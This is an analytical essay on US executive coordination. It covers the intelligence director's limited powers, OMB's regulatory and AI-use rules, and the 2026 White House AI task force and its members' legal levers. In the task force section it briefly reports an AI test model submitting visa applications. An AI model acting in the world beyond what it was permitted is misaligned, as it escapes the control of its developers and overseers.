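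If an agency does poorly, the director can investigate and recommend a remedy, including dismissals. Congress added this power in 2010 on a comply-or-explain basis, so an agency head who rejects the recommendation must give the congressional intelligence committees the reasons. This lets the director make a refusal embarrassing, but not fire an NSA officer.

### Choosing agency heads

A department needs the director's agreement to fill several top intelligence jobs, including the heads of the NSA and of the agencies that build spy satellites and analyze their images. If the director objects, the department's secretary may not fill the job or recommend anyone to the President, though either official can take the disagreement to the President. The Pentagon only has to consult the director about who will head the Defense Intelligence Agency. The director recommends a candidate to lead the CIA,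 but the President makes the nomination.

Here too, the director can block a candidate more easily than choose one, though a secretary who expects an objection may pick someone else. The power gives the director little influence over people already in their posts. An agency head who wants to keep the job usually has more to fear from the secretary.

### What the 2008 order changed

McConnell wanted to settle these overlaps by revising Executive Order 12333, the 1981 order that sets out the duties of each intelligence agency. Powell writes that earlier attempts had failed because any revision would cause cabinet disputes that the President would have to resolve personally. Bush was willing to resolve them, and signed the revised order in July 2008.

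The revised order requires agencies to implement the director's directives. Its main change is that a secretary who thinks a directive violates section 1018 must raise the matter with the director, the National Security Council or the President. Previously, a department could more easily delay carrying out a directive while lawyers argued about it. The order also gives the director a formal role in removing agency heads and a larger role in relations with foreign intelligence services.

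The order made quiet resistance harder but left the final decision with the President. A director who expected the President to side with a secretary had little reason to issue a directive that the secretary would fight.

### The dispute over station chiefs

Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who became the third director in January 2009, tested the director's authority over the agencies that May. He issued a directive saying that the director would choose the senior representative of all American intelligence in foreign capitals. In most capitals, the CIA's station chief, who runs its office there, held that role. Blair expected to choose the station chief nearly everywhere, but wanted to be able to choose another agency's officer in the few countries where that agency did most of the work, such as an NSA officer where the main business was working with an ally to intercept communications.

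The next day, CIA director Leon Panetta told the agency's staff abroad to disregard the directive. The CIA argued that having two American representatives instead of one would confuse foreign intelligence services. It also thought Blair's plan threatened the station chiefs' standing.

Blair had a good legal case. Under the statute, the Director of National Intelligence oversees relations with foreign intelligence services, and the CIA director coordinates them under his direction. The CIA belongs to no department, so section 1018 gave Panetta no clear protection, although the 2008 order had added some for the CIA director's own responsibilities. Panetta also reported to Blair, unlike the Secretary of Defense.

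The two men could not agree, and the argument went to James Jones, Obama's national security adviser, and Vice President Joe Biden. In November 2009 the White House sided with the CIA. Station chiefs would remain the senior representatives, and the CIA kept its direct line to the White House on covert action, over which Blair had also wanted more control.

Blair had given a written order to Panetta, his subordinate by law, who refused it in writing and won. Panetta had been Bill Clinton's chief of staff and knew how to argue a case in the White House, while Blair had spent his career in the Navy. This fits Neustadt's view that formal power is only one of the things an official bargains with. Other agencies probably also learned from Blair's public defeat that they could appeal his decisions to the White House.

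Blair announced his resignation in May 2010, after 16 months in the job. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people took this as a sign that he had been unable to use his powers, and that some doubted the post could work at all. The quarrel with Panetta was only one of the reasons he left. A man had tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, and two days before Blair's announcement the Senate Intelligence Committee published a list of 14 failures by the agencies in that case.

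### Is the office too weak?

By August 2010 there had been four directors in little more than five years. The first, John Negroponte, left after less than two years to become the second-ranking official at the State Department, which suggests that he did not think he was running American intelligence. McConnell told a conference in 2007 that he lacked the authority to lead the agencies, and the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote bills to give the director more authority. On this view, Congress created a director who would be blamed for an intelligence failure but could not give the orders needed to prevent it.

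The House Intelligence Committee thought the directors were partly to blame. It was disappointed that McConnell had not taken "a more directive role", and complained that his office had not decided whether its job was to coordinate work or carry it out. McConnell conceded that the 2004 act had significantly strengthened the director's powers and that the intelligence leadership had not fully explained them to the agencies.

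Clapper was more patient. He had been the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence, a post Rumsfeld had used to tighten his hold on the agencies. At his confirmation in 2010, Clapper said he did not plan to recommend any "dramatic change", and he stayed until January 2017, longer than the first three directors combined. His long tenure shows that a director could do the job without new powers on the scale McConnell wanted, though a director can also last by avoiding fights.

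Powell makes the fullest case that the office achieved something. His essay appeared in a collection that the CIA's journal published for the act's twentieth anniversary. The collection was written largely by people who had built or worked in the new system, and who therefore have an interest in showing that it worked. Powell discloses that he took part in nearly every meeting about the director's role, so he knows what happened but is also judging his own work.

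Powell's proudest example is the 2008 change to FISA, which he says took the first two directors and their staff almost three years of daily work. The law's flaws had been known since at least 1990, and Powell thinks it highly unlikely that anyone would have fixed them without a director. But the White House would have pressed Congress for a new law even without one, because the *New York Times* had revealed in December 2005 that the NSA was wiretapping without the warrants FISA required, and the surveillance needed a firmer legal basis. McConnell negotiated much of the new law and may well have changed its terms or sped it up.

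Powell also credits the office with the National Counterterrorism Center, which by 2010 had brought more than 30 intelligence, military and police networks into one place. Lawyers had to work through the rules on who could see each piece of information, and Powell argues that putting them under the director made this possible. However, Bush had ordered the center created in August 2004, four months before the act, and it grew out of an earlier center. Even with the center in place, the government failed to keep the bomber in the airliner plot off the plane. It already held information about him, including a warning from his father, but nobody connected it in time.

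Joint duty is stronger evidence that the directors can constrain the agencies. An agency has little reason to lend its best people to a rival, and officers have little reason to leave the bosses who decide their promotions. The directors used their power over personnel policy to make service outside an officer's own agency a condition of reaching senior rank, and the agencies adopted a rule they probably would not have chosen. Congress had made a similar change in the armed forces in 1986. It is hard to say how much the rule has improved intelligence, since nobody can compare the results with what the same agencies would have produced without it.

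Both assessments can be right about different kinds of decision. White House czars did best on single decisions, but the intelligence director seems to have done better on recurring ones. Blair lost a single, highly visible dispute even though the law was on his side. The office had more success with budgets, promotion rules and shared computer networks, which come up every year and which few people outside the agencies notice. A permanent staff and a statute are most useful for this kind of work, but they don't help much when an agency can get the President's advisers to overrule the director.

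Powell would accept part of this. He writes that splitting authority between the director and the departments made the President's support even more important, and that Bush's public and private backing was critical in the early years.

### Cuts and changes since 2025

The director's office needs staff for its slower work, and it has lost many of them since 2025. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the first director of Trump's second term, announced a plan to cut the staff by more than 40% and close or shrink several of the office's centers. Supporters of cuts saw the office as an extra layer that duplicated the agencies' work. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed capping the staff at 650.

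The law that Congress passed in December 2025 was milder than Cotton's proposal. It repealed the power to transfer staff and required the director to set a target size for the office within 120 days, but it imposed no fixed limit. It also required the director to close the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, though the office had to continue the center's work. Congress did not change the director's powers over the budget and transfers of money.

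Gabbard left in June 2026, and Trump installed Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence experience, as acting director. That month the office fired six people and sent 45 back to the agencies that had lent them. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* described the cuts as removing people whose tasks were outdated or who had none. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* that a senior official had also been put on leave. Staff on loan can be especially useful to a coordinator because they know whom to call in their own agencies, so losing 45 of them could do disproportionate harm.

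On July 28 Pulte announced a fifth round of dismissals and said the office was about 30% smaller than it had been weeks earlier. He gave no details that would let anyone check the figure, according to the Associated Press report *Senate confirms Jay Clayton as nation's intelligence director* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026).

The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, that evening by 51 votes to 47, with no Democrat in favor. In June Trump had abruptly told him not to appear at his first confirmation hearing, which delayed the nomination by weeks, according to Roll Call's *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2026). The Senate must approve a permanent director, but Trump was still able to put someone of his own choosing in charge for much of the summer, and that person shrank the office.

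Clayton has since tried to return the office to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies. Palmer (2026), in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*, relays a *New York Times* report, based on unnamed sources, that he removed a team Gabbard had set up to declassify old files, fired or reassigned several officials and appointed a new chief operating officer. He also canceled plans for a firing range and a private dining room. These decisions all concern his own office, where the director does have the power to command, so they do not show whether the Pentagon's agencies will follow his lead.

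Congress may make more changes. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would abolish the council through which department heads advise the director on the budget, along with several smaller units. It would also have the head of the NSA direct and coordinate the interception of communications across all the agencies, and state in law that the Director of National Intelligence has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers. The committee approved the bill 14 to 3 in May, before Pulte arrived and before Clayton also took on AI policy in October. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described Clayton's added role as a move into broad domestic technology and economic policy.

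## What makes federal agencies follow AI rules set at the centre?

Federal agencies follow central rules most reliably when they need outside approval before they can act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, must approve most new regulations before agencies can issue them. OMB has also issued binding rules on how agencies use AI, but it leaves each agency to judge whether its own systems comply. The Chief AI Officers Council, where the officials responsible for AI at the large agencies meet, cannot delay or block an agency's actions.

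### Clearing regulations

A department that wants to issue an important regulation, such as a limit on a pollutant, must first send the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small part of OMB. Ronald Reagan began this review in 1981, and later presidents have kept its main features, according to a Congressional Research Service report (Stuessy, 2025). OIRA's staff check the agency's estimates of costs and benefits, collect comments from other departments and compare the draft with the President's priorities. The agency cannot publish the regulation until the review ends or the time allowed for it runs out, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. OIRA clears most drafts after changes to the text.

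If the staff find serious faults, OIRA can send the draft back to the agency for reconsideration, with a return letter giving the reasons. The grounds OIRA lists include poor analysis and conflict with a statute or the President's policies. The agency may revise the draft and submit it again, so a return letter works more like a delay than a veto.

Agencies rarely publish a rule over OIRA's objection, even though Congress has usually given the power to make the rule to the agency, not OIRA. An agency head who did so would be disobeying a presidential order, and the President can dismiss most agency heads. The agency also needs OMB's support for its next budget request. Under Bill Clinton's 1993 order, which still governs OIRA's review, the two sides can instead take a dispute to the President or Vice President. But the draft rule waits in the meantime, so an agency in a hurry has good reason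 to settle.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB* counts 449 OMB reviews in 2025, down from 554 in 2024 and 669 in 2020. Returns are much rarer. The Center for Progressive Reform (2013), which favors stronger regulation, counted nine return letters in the ten years to March 2013. Even at 500 reviews a year, that would be about one return for every 550 reviews. Agencies withdrew 399 drafts over the same period, and the group thinks many of these withdrawals were probably at OIRA's request. Some must have had other causes, because new officials often pull their predecessors' unfinished rules after a change of president, as in 2009. Still, the withdrawals suggest that a count of returns understates OIRA's influence.

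GAO found better evidence in 2003, when it examined 85 rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*, OIRA had significantly affected more than a third of them, but most often it suggested changes to the explanatory text published with a rule. *Federal Rulemaking* also describes OIRA as a "counselor" to agencies under Clinton and a "gatekeeper" under Reagan and both Bushes. OIRA's power to delay rules was much the same under all four, so its effect seems to depend partly on how hard a President wants it to push.

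Until 2025 OIRA's review did not cover independent regulatory agencies, which Congress set up to work at some distance from the President. OIRA's *EO Review Counts* had recorded 47,465 reviews by April 2024, including 5,386 for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and five for the Federal Communications Commission. In February 2025 Donald Trump extended the review to the independent agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register (2025), covers the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks but not its decisions on monetary policy. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) calls these bodies "historically independent" agencies. How much the change matters will depend on whether the President can dismiss the agencies' heads, a power Congress had tried to restrict at several of them.

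### Rules for agencies' own AI

An agency can usually start using an AI tool without issuing a regulation, so OIRA never sees it and a different set of OMB rules applies. OMB director Russell Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, told agencies to adopt AI faster but to apply safeguards to the riskiest uses. His memorandum, dated April 3, 2025 and known as M-25-21, replaced a Biden memo from March 2024 and kept many of the same safeguards. It covers independent agencies but not national security systems, which Trump addressed in a separate memorandum in June 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

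The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety, or certain other interests such as critical infrastructure. Vought listed 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, policing, immigration risk assessments, government benefits and federal hiring. An agency official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a particular use does not meet the definition.

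A benefits agency might use a model to flag suspicious claims. Fraud detection is on the list, so the agency must presume the model is high-impact. If staff deny claims mainly because the model flagged them, the presumption holds. But an official might decide that the flag only affects which files staff open first, and that a person then judges each claim on other evidence. The safeguards would then no longer apply, even though the flag might still determine whose claims staff examine closely.

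For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the people who operate it and make sure humans oversee it. The agency must also collect feedback and, where appropriate, give people affected by a decision a human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had one year, until April 3, 2026, to put these safeguards in place. If a system still fell short, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it.

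The memo gives an agency two ways to keep running a high-impact system without all the safeguards. The agency can run the system as a pilot, if the program is small and short and the chief AI officer certifies it. The officer can also waive particular safeguards after determining in writing that they would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, but does not need OMB's consent.

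Agencies must also list their AI uses each year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set deadlines of December 22, 2025 for sending the lists to OMB and January 28, 2026 for publishing them. The Defense Department and intelligence agencies do not have to file. Other agencies may withhold information the law protects, but not to avoid embarrassment or hide a violation of the law. They must also publish a summary of every waiver.

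OMB has since added rules about buying AI. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to make sure new contracts for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, require compliance with the administration's principles on truthfulness and political neutrality.

Agencies must follow these AI rules, unlike the advice of most coordinators. But they do not need OMB's approval before using an AI system, and the memo sets no penalty for missing the deadline. While a draft regulation cannot go ahead until OIRA finishes reviewing it, a high-impact AI system already in use keeps running until the agency itself decides to stop it.

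### The Chief AI Officers Council

Vought's memo also required OMB to convene and chair a council of chief AI officers from the agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, which include all the cabinet departments. The White House science office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have seats too. The council coordinates how agencies develop and use AI, helps them comply with the memo, and shares templates, technical resources and good examples. It expires in April 2030 unless OMB renews it.

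The memo does not let the council approve or stop a system, grant or cancel a waiver, or inspect an agency's records. The council also does not oversee AI in national security systems. A chief AI officer who thinks another department has misclassified a tool can raise it at a meeting, but the other department can ignore the point. The chair has more influence than the members, but that comes from working for OMB.

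A council like this can still help agencies that want to comply but do not know how. An agency that has never written an impact assessment will probably welcome another's template. The council has less to offer an agency that sees a safeguard as an obstacle. The council's effect is also hard to measure, because OMB's binding rules cover the same subjects and would have caused some of the same changes anyway.

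### What agencies reported

The rules have clearly led agencies to disclose more. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, 105% more than in 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports lower growth, probably because it started from a later, larger version of the 2024 count. Some of the growth came from broader reporting rather than new uses. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began to include research projects.

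Agencies declared about 12% of these uses high-impact, or roughly 430, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had the most. The equivalent categories made up roughly 16% in 2024, though NASA's additions account for part of the fall. Agencies listed another 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined that they were not. Many explained that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a test that Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

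The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) relied heavily on this option. In January 2026 it had 51 high-impact AI uses and 46 that it had determined were not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that the tool only produced address data.

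The April deadline provides a better test of whether the rules changed anything. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when reporters asked 28 agencies how they had complied:

- Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard questions for 90 high-impact systems in use. It moved four others back to development or retired them.
- The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short, without naming one.
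- NASA said it had removed uses that did not meet the requirements. It kept one high-impact system whose independent review was unfinished.
- The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, and the EPA did the same with a records system.
- Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services neither replied nor posted updated inventories.

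None of these agencies named a system it had shut down for failing the safeguards. The four systems at Veterans Affairs come closest, since their status changed around the deadline, but the department may have had other reasons. Agencies often drop software because it is expensive or does not work well, and about 9% of all the uses in the government's 2025 inventory were already retired.

Waivers were even rarer. FedScoop found one in use, at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived the tool's independent review, though the department didn't have to review it because it classified the tool as not high-impact. Agencies probably have little use for waivers because it is easier to reclassify a system as not high-impact, which removes all the safeguards, while a waiver lifts only certain ones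 and must be renewed every year.

Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, more than three months late. The update filled in most of the missing safeguard information, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The department also moved a license-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot" status and deleted the answers about the reader's safeguards. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity-checking tool for travelers without giving a reason in the inventory, although Vought's memo requires agencies to publish one. The department raised an airport screening tool to high-impact.

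Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people by their faces or fingerprints, shows how little the rules can do until an agency is ready to comply. Officers had been using it since May 2025, but in the Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) entry for the 2025 inventory, DHS listed testing, the impact assessment, independent review and the appeal process as still in progress. The app was still in use after the April deadline. Under a system like OIRA's, that work would have had to be finished before officers could use the app.

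Inventories do not record the tools that agencies avoided because of the rules. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, thought agencies were avoiding too many. In August 2026 it told them that AI for writing job announcements or helping to evaluate applicants is usually not high-impact (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, complained that "overly cautious" agencies had assumed that any AI used in hiring was covered. Starr wanted agencies to use more AI, which gave him a reason to exaggerate their caution. But if he was right, the rules had constrained some agencies in a way that counts of waivers and shutdowns would not show.

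Outside investigators have mostly questioned whether the records are reliable. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that Homeland Security did not verify whether it had correctly characterized each use in its inventory. Early in 2025, Biometric Update reported that the department's inspector general had found weak oversight of privacy and civil liberties in its use of AI. Both findings predate Vought's memo, so they do not measure compliance with it, but they suggest caution about a department's own statement that its safeguards are complete.

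### One system from declaration to retirement

In February 2019, ICE began using an algorithm called the Hurricane Score for people it monitored in the community, instead of detaining them, while their immigration cases continued. The algorithm was trained on closed cases and estimated each person's risk of absconding on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest. In a letter reported by Fortune (2024), the department's chief AI officer, Eric Hysen, wrote that the factors included how many violations a person had, how long they had been in the program and whether they had a travel document. Officers considered the score along with other information when deciding how closely to monitor someone.

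In the 2024 inventory, the department declared the score "rights-impacting", the Biden-era label for AI that could affect people's rights (ICTworks, *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, 2026). Tech Policy Press reported that the department had closed some other AI programs by the end of that year but kept this one.

The next declaration came under Vought's rules. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025 lists the score as high-impact, even though the department described it as one of many factors, the kind of argument it used elsewhere to avoid that label. The department answered yes on testing, the impact assessment, monitoring and training, and reported that the chief AI officer had done the independent review. It called a fail-safe "not applicable" and said that law, operational limits or government guidance ruled out an appeal. The score went through the process without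 a waiver, although anyone wrongly rated a 5 had no way to appeal.

Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, points to a flaw that an appeal might have exposed. The algorithm took into account how closely ICE was already monitoring a person, so closer monitoring could raise someone's score, and the higher score could justify still closer monitoring. Officers were supposed to use their own judgment, but a busy officer who trusted the score might not have noticed the problem.

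ICE retired the Hurricane Score between January and July 2026. Given the timing, the April deadline may have played a part, but the department gave no reason and had already reported that the main safeguards were in place. Wirtschafter speculated to FedScoop that the tool had not helped ICE as intended. ICE might well have retired the score even without Vought's rules.

### Officers who check their own agencies

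Critics argue that a chief AI officer is a weak check on the officer's own agency. The officer works for the agency head, who may want a tool running quickly. Vought's memo makes the officer responsible for promoting AI as well as managing its risks. It also lets agencies give the job to their chief information officer, who may have bought the system under review. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk described the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". Mackler calls the wider arrangement self-certification and wants independent audits. She cites records obtained through a lawsuit, which show that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024 while the public inventory listed 23.

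Defenders can reply that these officers know the systems best. If a veterans' hospital uses software to help read breast scans, its staff know how much doctors trust it and what would happen to patients if it were switched off. A waiver depends on that kind of judgment. Outside approval would also take a lot of work. The 2025 inventory lists roughly 430 high-impact uses, almost as many as the 449 regulatory reviews OMB conducted that year, and a typical OIRA review takes about two and a half months. The officers also face some limits. They cannot delegate waivers to junior staff, and the National Archives allows its officer to grant them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

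So far, chief AI officers have not handed out waivers freely, as some feared they would. Classification is the larger weakness, because a program can avoid every safeguard by arguing that a human makes the final decision. The officers can overrule that classification at any time, but doing so creates work for their colleagues and slows the adoption of AI, which the officers are also supposed to encourage.

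An agency's knowledge of its own AI system is a good reason to let it write the assessment, but a weaker reason to give it the last word. Agencies also know their regulations better than OIRA does, yet OIRA's reviews led to changes in more than a third of the rules GAO examined. An outside auditor could check a sample of the 110 uses that agencies exempted, without having to clear every AI system in advance, to find out whether the AI had as little influence on decisions as the agencies claimed.

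## What can the White House AI task force of 2026 require of anyone?

OMB can issue AI rules that agencies must follow, although the agencies judge their own compliance. The Super Intelligence Force, the task force Donald Trump created in October 2026, appears unable to issue binding rules. According to published accounts of its charter, it studies risks, consults people and makes recommendations to the President. Some of its members can sue companies or cancel their contracts, but those powers come from their other jobs and predate the task force.

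### From Sacks to Wiles to Clayton

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026. He had access to the President. A photograph in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* shows him in the Oval Office in December 2025, watching Trump sign an executive order. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took over the work after Sacks. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls her the "undisputed AI wrangler" for about eight months, during which she organized the many departments and agencies dealing with AI.

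Wiles had leverage that earlier czars such as Kristine Gebbie lacked. A chief of staff manages the President's time and staff, so a department that ignores her on AI may struggle to be heard on other issues. Nixon's transportation secretary had this problem after he offended John Ehrlichman.

By September Trump wanted someone to concentrate on AI. The frontrunner was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led talks with China on the subject. On September 25 Trump ruled him out but said he still planned to appoint an adviser and create an "AI force", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026). Four days later Gold (2026) reported in *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* that neither plan had made concrete progress. Scott Kupor, who heads the Office of Personnel Management, was another possible choice. On October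 4 Trump announced the task force and put Jay Clayton in charge. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) write in *Trump's cyber chief is leaving before Democrats take over the Senate* that the administration's AI team had "taken shape on the fly".

### What the charter allows

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, at its first official meeting. That started a 120-day period for its work, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), so it should report around February 12, 2027. Until then it is to review the risks of AI, consult widely and decide what to recommend. Trump said it would hear from consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and providers of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, Fortune reported. According to the announcement of the charter, it will also "engage with frontier model developers", the companies that build the most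 advanced AI.

Press accounts of the task force's charter do not mention any power to approve a model before release, set standards that companies must meet, demand documents or fine anyone. They also mention no role in departments' budgets, so the task force lacks even the power to certify budgets that Barry McCaffrey used against the Pentagon. Nor do they mention any duty to explain a refusal of its recommendations. That leaves it with information, meetings and publicity, which are the weakest means a coordinator can have.

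Trump could turn a task force recommendation into an executive order that agencies must follow, but the order could not give those agencies powers over AI companies that Congress has never granted.

At its first meeting the task force commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts. The study will cover three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems
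- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those that can do good or harm
- "model control and accountability", which presumably includes whether a developer can keep control of its model and who answers for the damage if it cannot.

The task force and the scientists it has asked for a study are both advisory, so a warning from the scientists would have to persuade the task force and then Trump before an agency acted on it. The study could still be useful if officials who disagree about regulation accept the same account of the risks, but it must arrive well before February to affect the task force's recommendations. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Stan, who cites a White House account reported by Bloomberg.

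The task force has already faced one incident, in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. That week, its leaders warned AI companies about reporting incidents late but, as Stan quotes the warning, they named no penalty. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is to build the system through which labs would report such incidents.

A lab has some reason to hesitate before using that system, because the task force includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who could start an investigation, and a Pentagon official whose department could stop buying the lab's products. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by having pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, instead of to the regulator. The task force could offer labs some similar protection, but only if the agencies that can punish them agreed.

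### Powers that belong to the members

Trump named four people to lead the task force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members. The table separates each person's role on the task force from the legal power of their main job.

| Member | Main job | Work for the task force | Legal power from the main job |
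|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chairs it and helps run a working group on the companies' AI accord | Runs his own office; has budget and priority-setting powers over intelligence agencies |
| Andrew Ferguson | FTC chairman | One of the four leaders | Leads a commission that can investigate and sue companies |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon chief technology officer | Vice chair; builds the incident reporting system | Helps decide which technology the military adopts |
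| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Consults energy, manufacturing, security and financial firms | Oversees federal hiring |
| JD Vance | Vice President | Member | Very little over departments or companies |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury Secretary | Member | Runs the Treasury, including its sanctions and financial rules |

Ferguson's agency, the FTC, has the most direct power over companies. It enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and it can demand documents while it investigates. If a lab told its customers that outside experts test every model before release, then skipped the tests, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive and seek an order against the company. The company could face financial penalties if it later broke the order.

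The same reasoning might give some legal force to the accord that AI chief executives signed in September, which Trump calls "morally binding". But the FTC would have to show that a broken promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, and a promise made to the White House might not meet that test. Ferguson also needs the commission to approve a case, and a company can fight it in court for years.

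None of the four leaders is from the Commerce Department, though it runs the government's voluntary model reviews and controls exports. According to Isenstadt and Curi, Commerce export controls in 2026 "effectively scrubbed" Anthropic's models from the internet. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then held technical meetings with the company's leaders over the summer. So before the task force existed, the government had already used a power that Clayton does not have to force a major change on an AI company.

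Clayton may still be able to make these separate powers more effective. A company that negotiates with him knows that his colleagues can sue it or buy from someone else. If a lab yields to him for that reason, the agencies' legal powers are mostly responsible, as they were when Carol Browner bargained with carmakers in 2009.

### Ending contracts under NSPM-11

As a customer, the government can also put pressure on AI companies. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (The White House, 2026), which sets AI policy for the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It requires officials to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Clayton is responsible for systems vital to the intelligence agencies, the Secretary of War (the administration's title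 for the Secretary of Defense) for those vital to the military, and other agency heads for their own national security systems.

This gives Clayton something close to a power of command, though it comes from his post as intelligence director and predates the task force. He may use it only as far as the law permits, and the memorandum does not change the legal authority of department heads. An order from Clayton to cancel a National Security Agency contract could therefore revive his office's old dispute with the Pentagon.

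Officials can end a contract "for default" or "for convenience". Default normally means that the contractor failed to do what it agreed to do, so a company that delivered a working model but offended the administration would probably not be in default. The government could still end the contract for convenience, which means that it no longer wants the work, but it would usually pay for the work already done.

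It is harder to tell what conduct would count. The memorandum defines terms such as "reliability" and "steerability", but not "pattern of conduct", and most of its policies are instructions to government agencies. The clearest policy for companies is that none may have the ability to block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on.

A lab might forbid certain kinds of surveillance in its terms of use and reserve the right to cut off a customer who breaks them. These terms could be a point to negotiate in a single contract, but if the lab insisted on them with several agencies, officials could call it a pattern. They could also cite the memorandum's policy against AI that embeds "ideological bias", a phrase people interpret very differently.

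So the clause mainly discourages companies from keeping control over how the government uses their models. It does much less to make them delay a risky release. The memorandum says that agencies should adopt only reliable and controllable AI, and an agency could drop a careless lab on that ground. But it also tells agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". It gave Clayton's office and the Pentagon 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could get new models quickly from several vendors. The deadline was October 3, the day before Trump asked Clayton to lead a task force to study AI's risks.

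Buying from several vendors also makes the threat to cancel more believable, because an agency that depends on a single lab cannot easily drop it. The agency head may set up a process for granting waivers of up to a year when the agency still needs the company. The head must report each waiver to the President's science and national security advisers within 30 days, but does not need their consent. OMB's waivers for high-impact AI work in much the same way.

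The clause covers subcontractors, so a lab could lose business when its model is part of another firm's product. A lab that sells little to national security agencies has less to lose. Even so, the clause may change what companies do before any official uses it to cancel a contract, since some may rewrite their terms on legal advice. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), that the memorandum's policies would probably become contract requirements, and advised AI providers to follow them closely.

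### A task force of people who disagree

The members disagree on how much the government should ask of AI companies. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes two camps. Wiles and Bessent worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary model reviews. Sacks and Michael worried that new regulation or slower development would weaken competition among the leading companies. Sacks was no longer czar when Curi wrote in October, but she still counted him among the people who shaped the administration's approach.

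Curi writes that people expect Clayton to bring cohesion to the group, much as he does with the intelligence agencies. But he has statutory powers over those agencies' budgets and priorities, and no such powers over Ferguson, Michael or Bessent. Even with those powers, his predecessors lost arguments with the agencies.

Kupor, speaking for the task force, told Curi that the administration was right not to rush into legislation. He said the worst mistake would be to write rules that assumed "a static set of knowledge" and then had unintended consequences. The arrival of models that could find security flaws very quickly gives his argument some support. A law written in January 2026 might have barely covered them, or required tests that newer models had already made useless.

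His argument works best against detailed technical rules. A law could instead require labs to report a serious breach within three days, which would make as much sense for next year's models as for this year's. Congress can also set a goal and let an agency update the details, as it did with vehicle emissions. The task force itself relies on old law. The FTC's ban on deceptive practices dates from 1938, and the commission can still apply it to an AI company.

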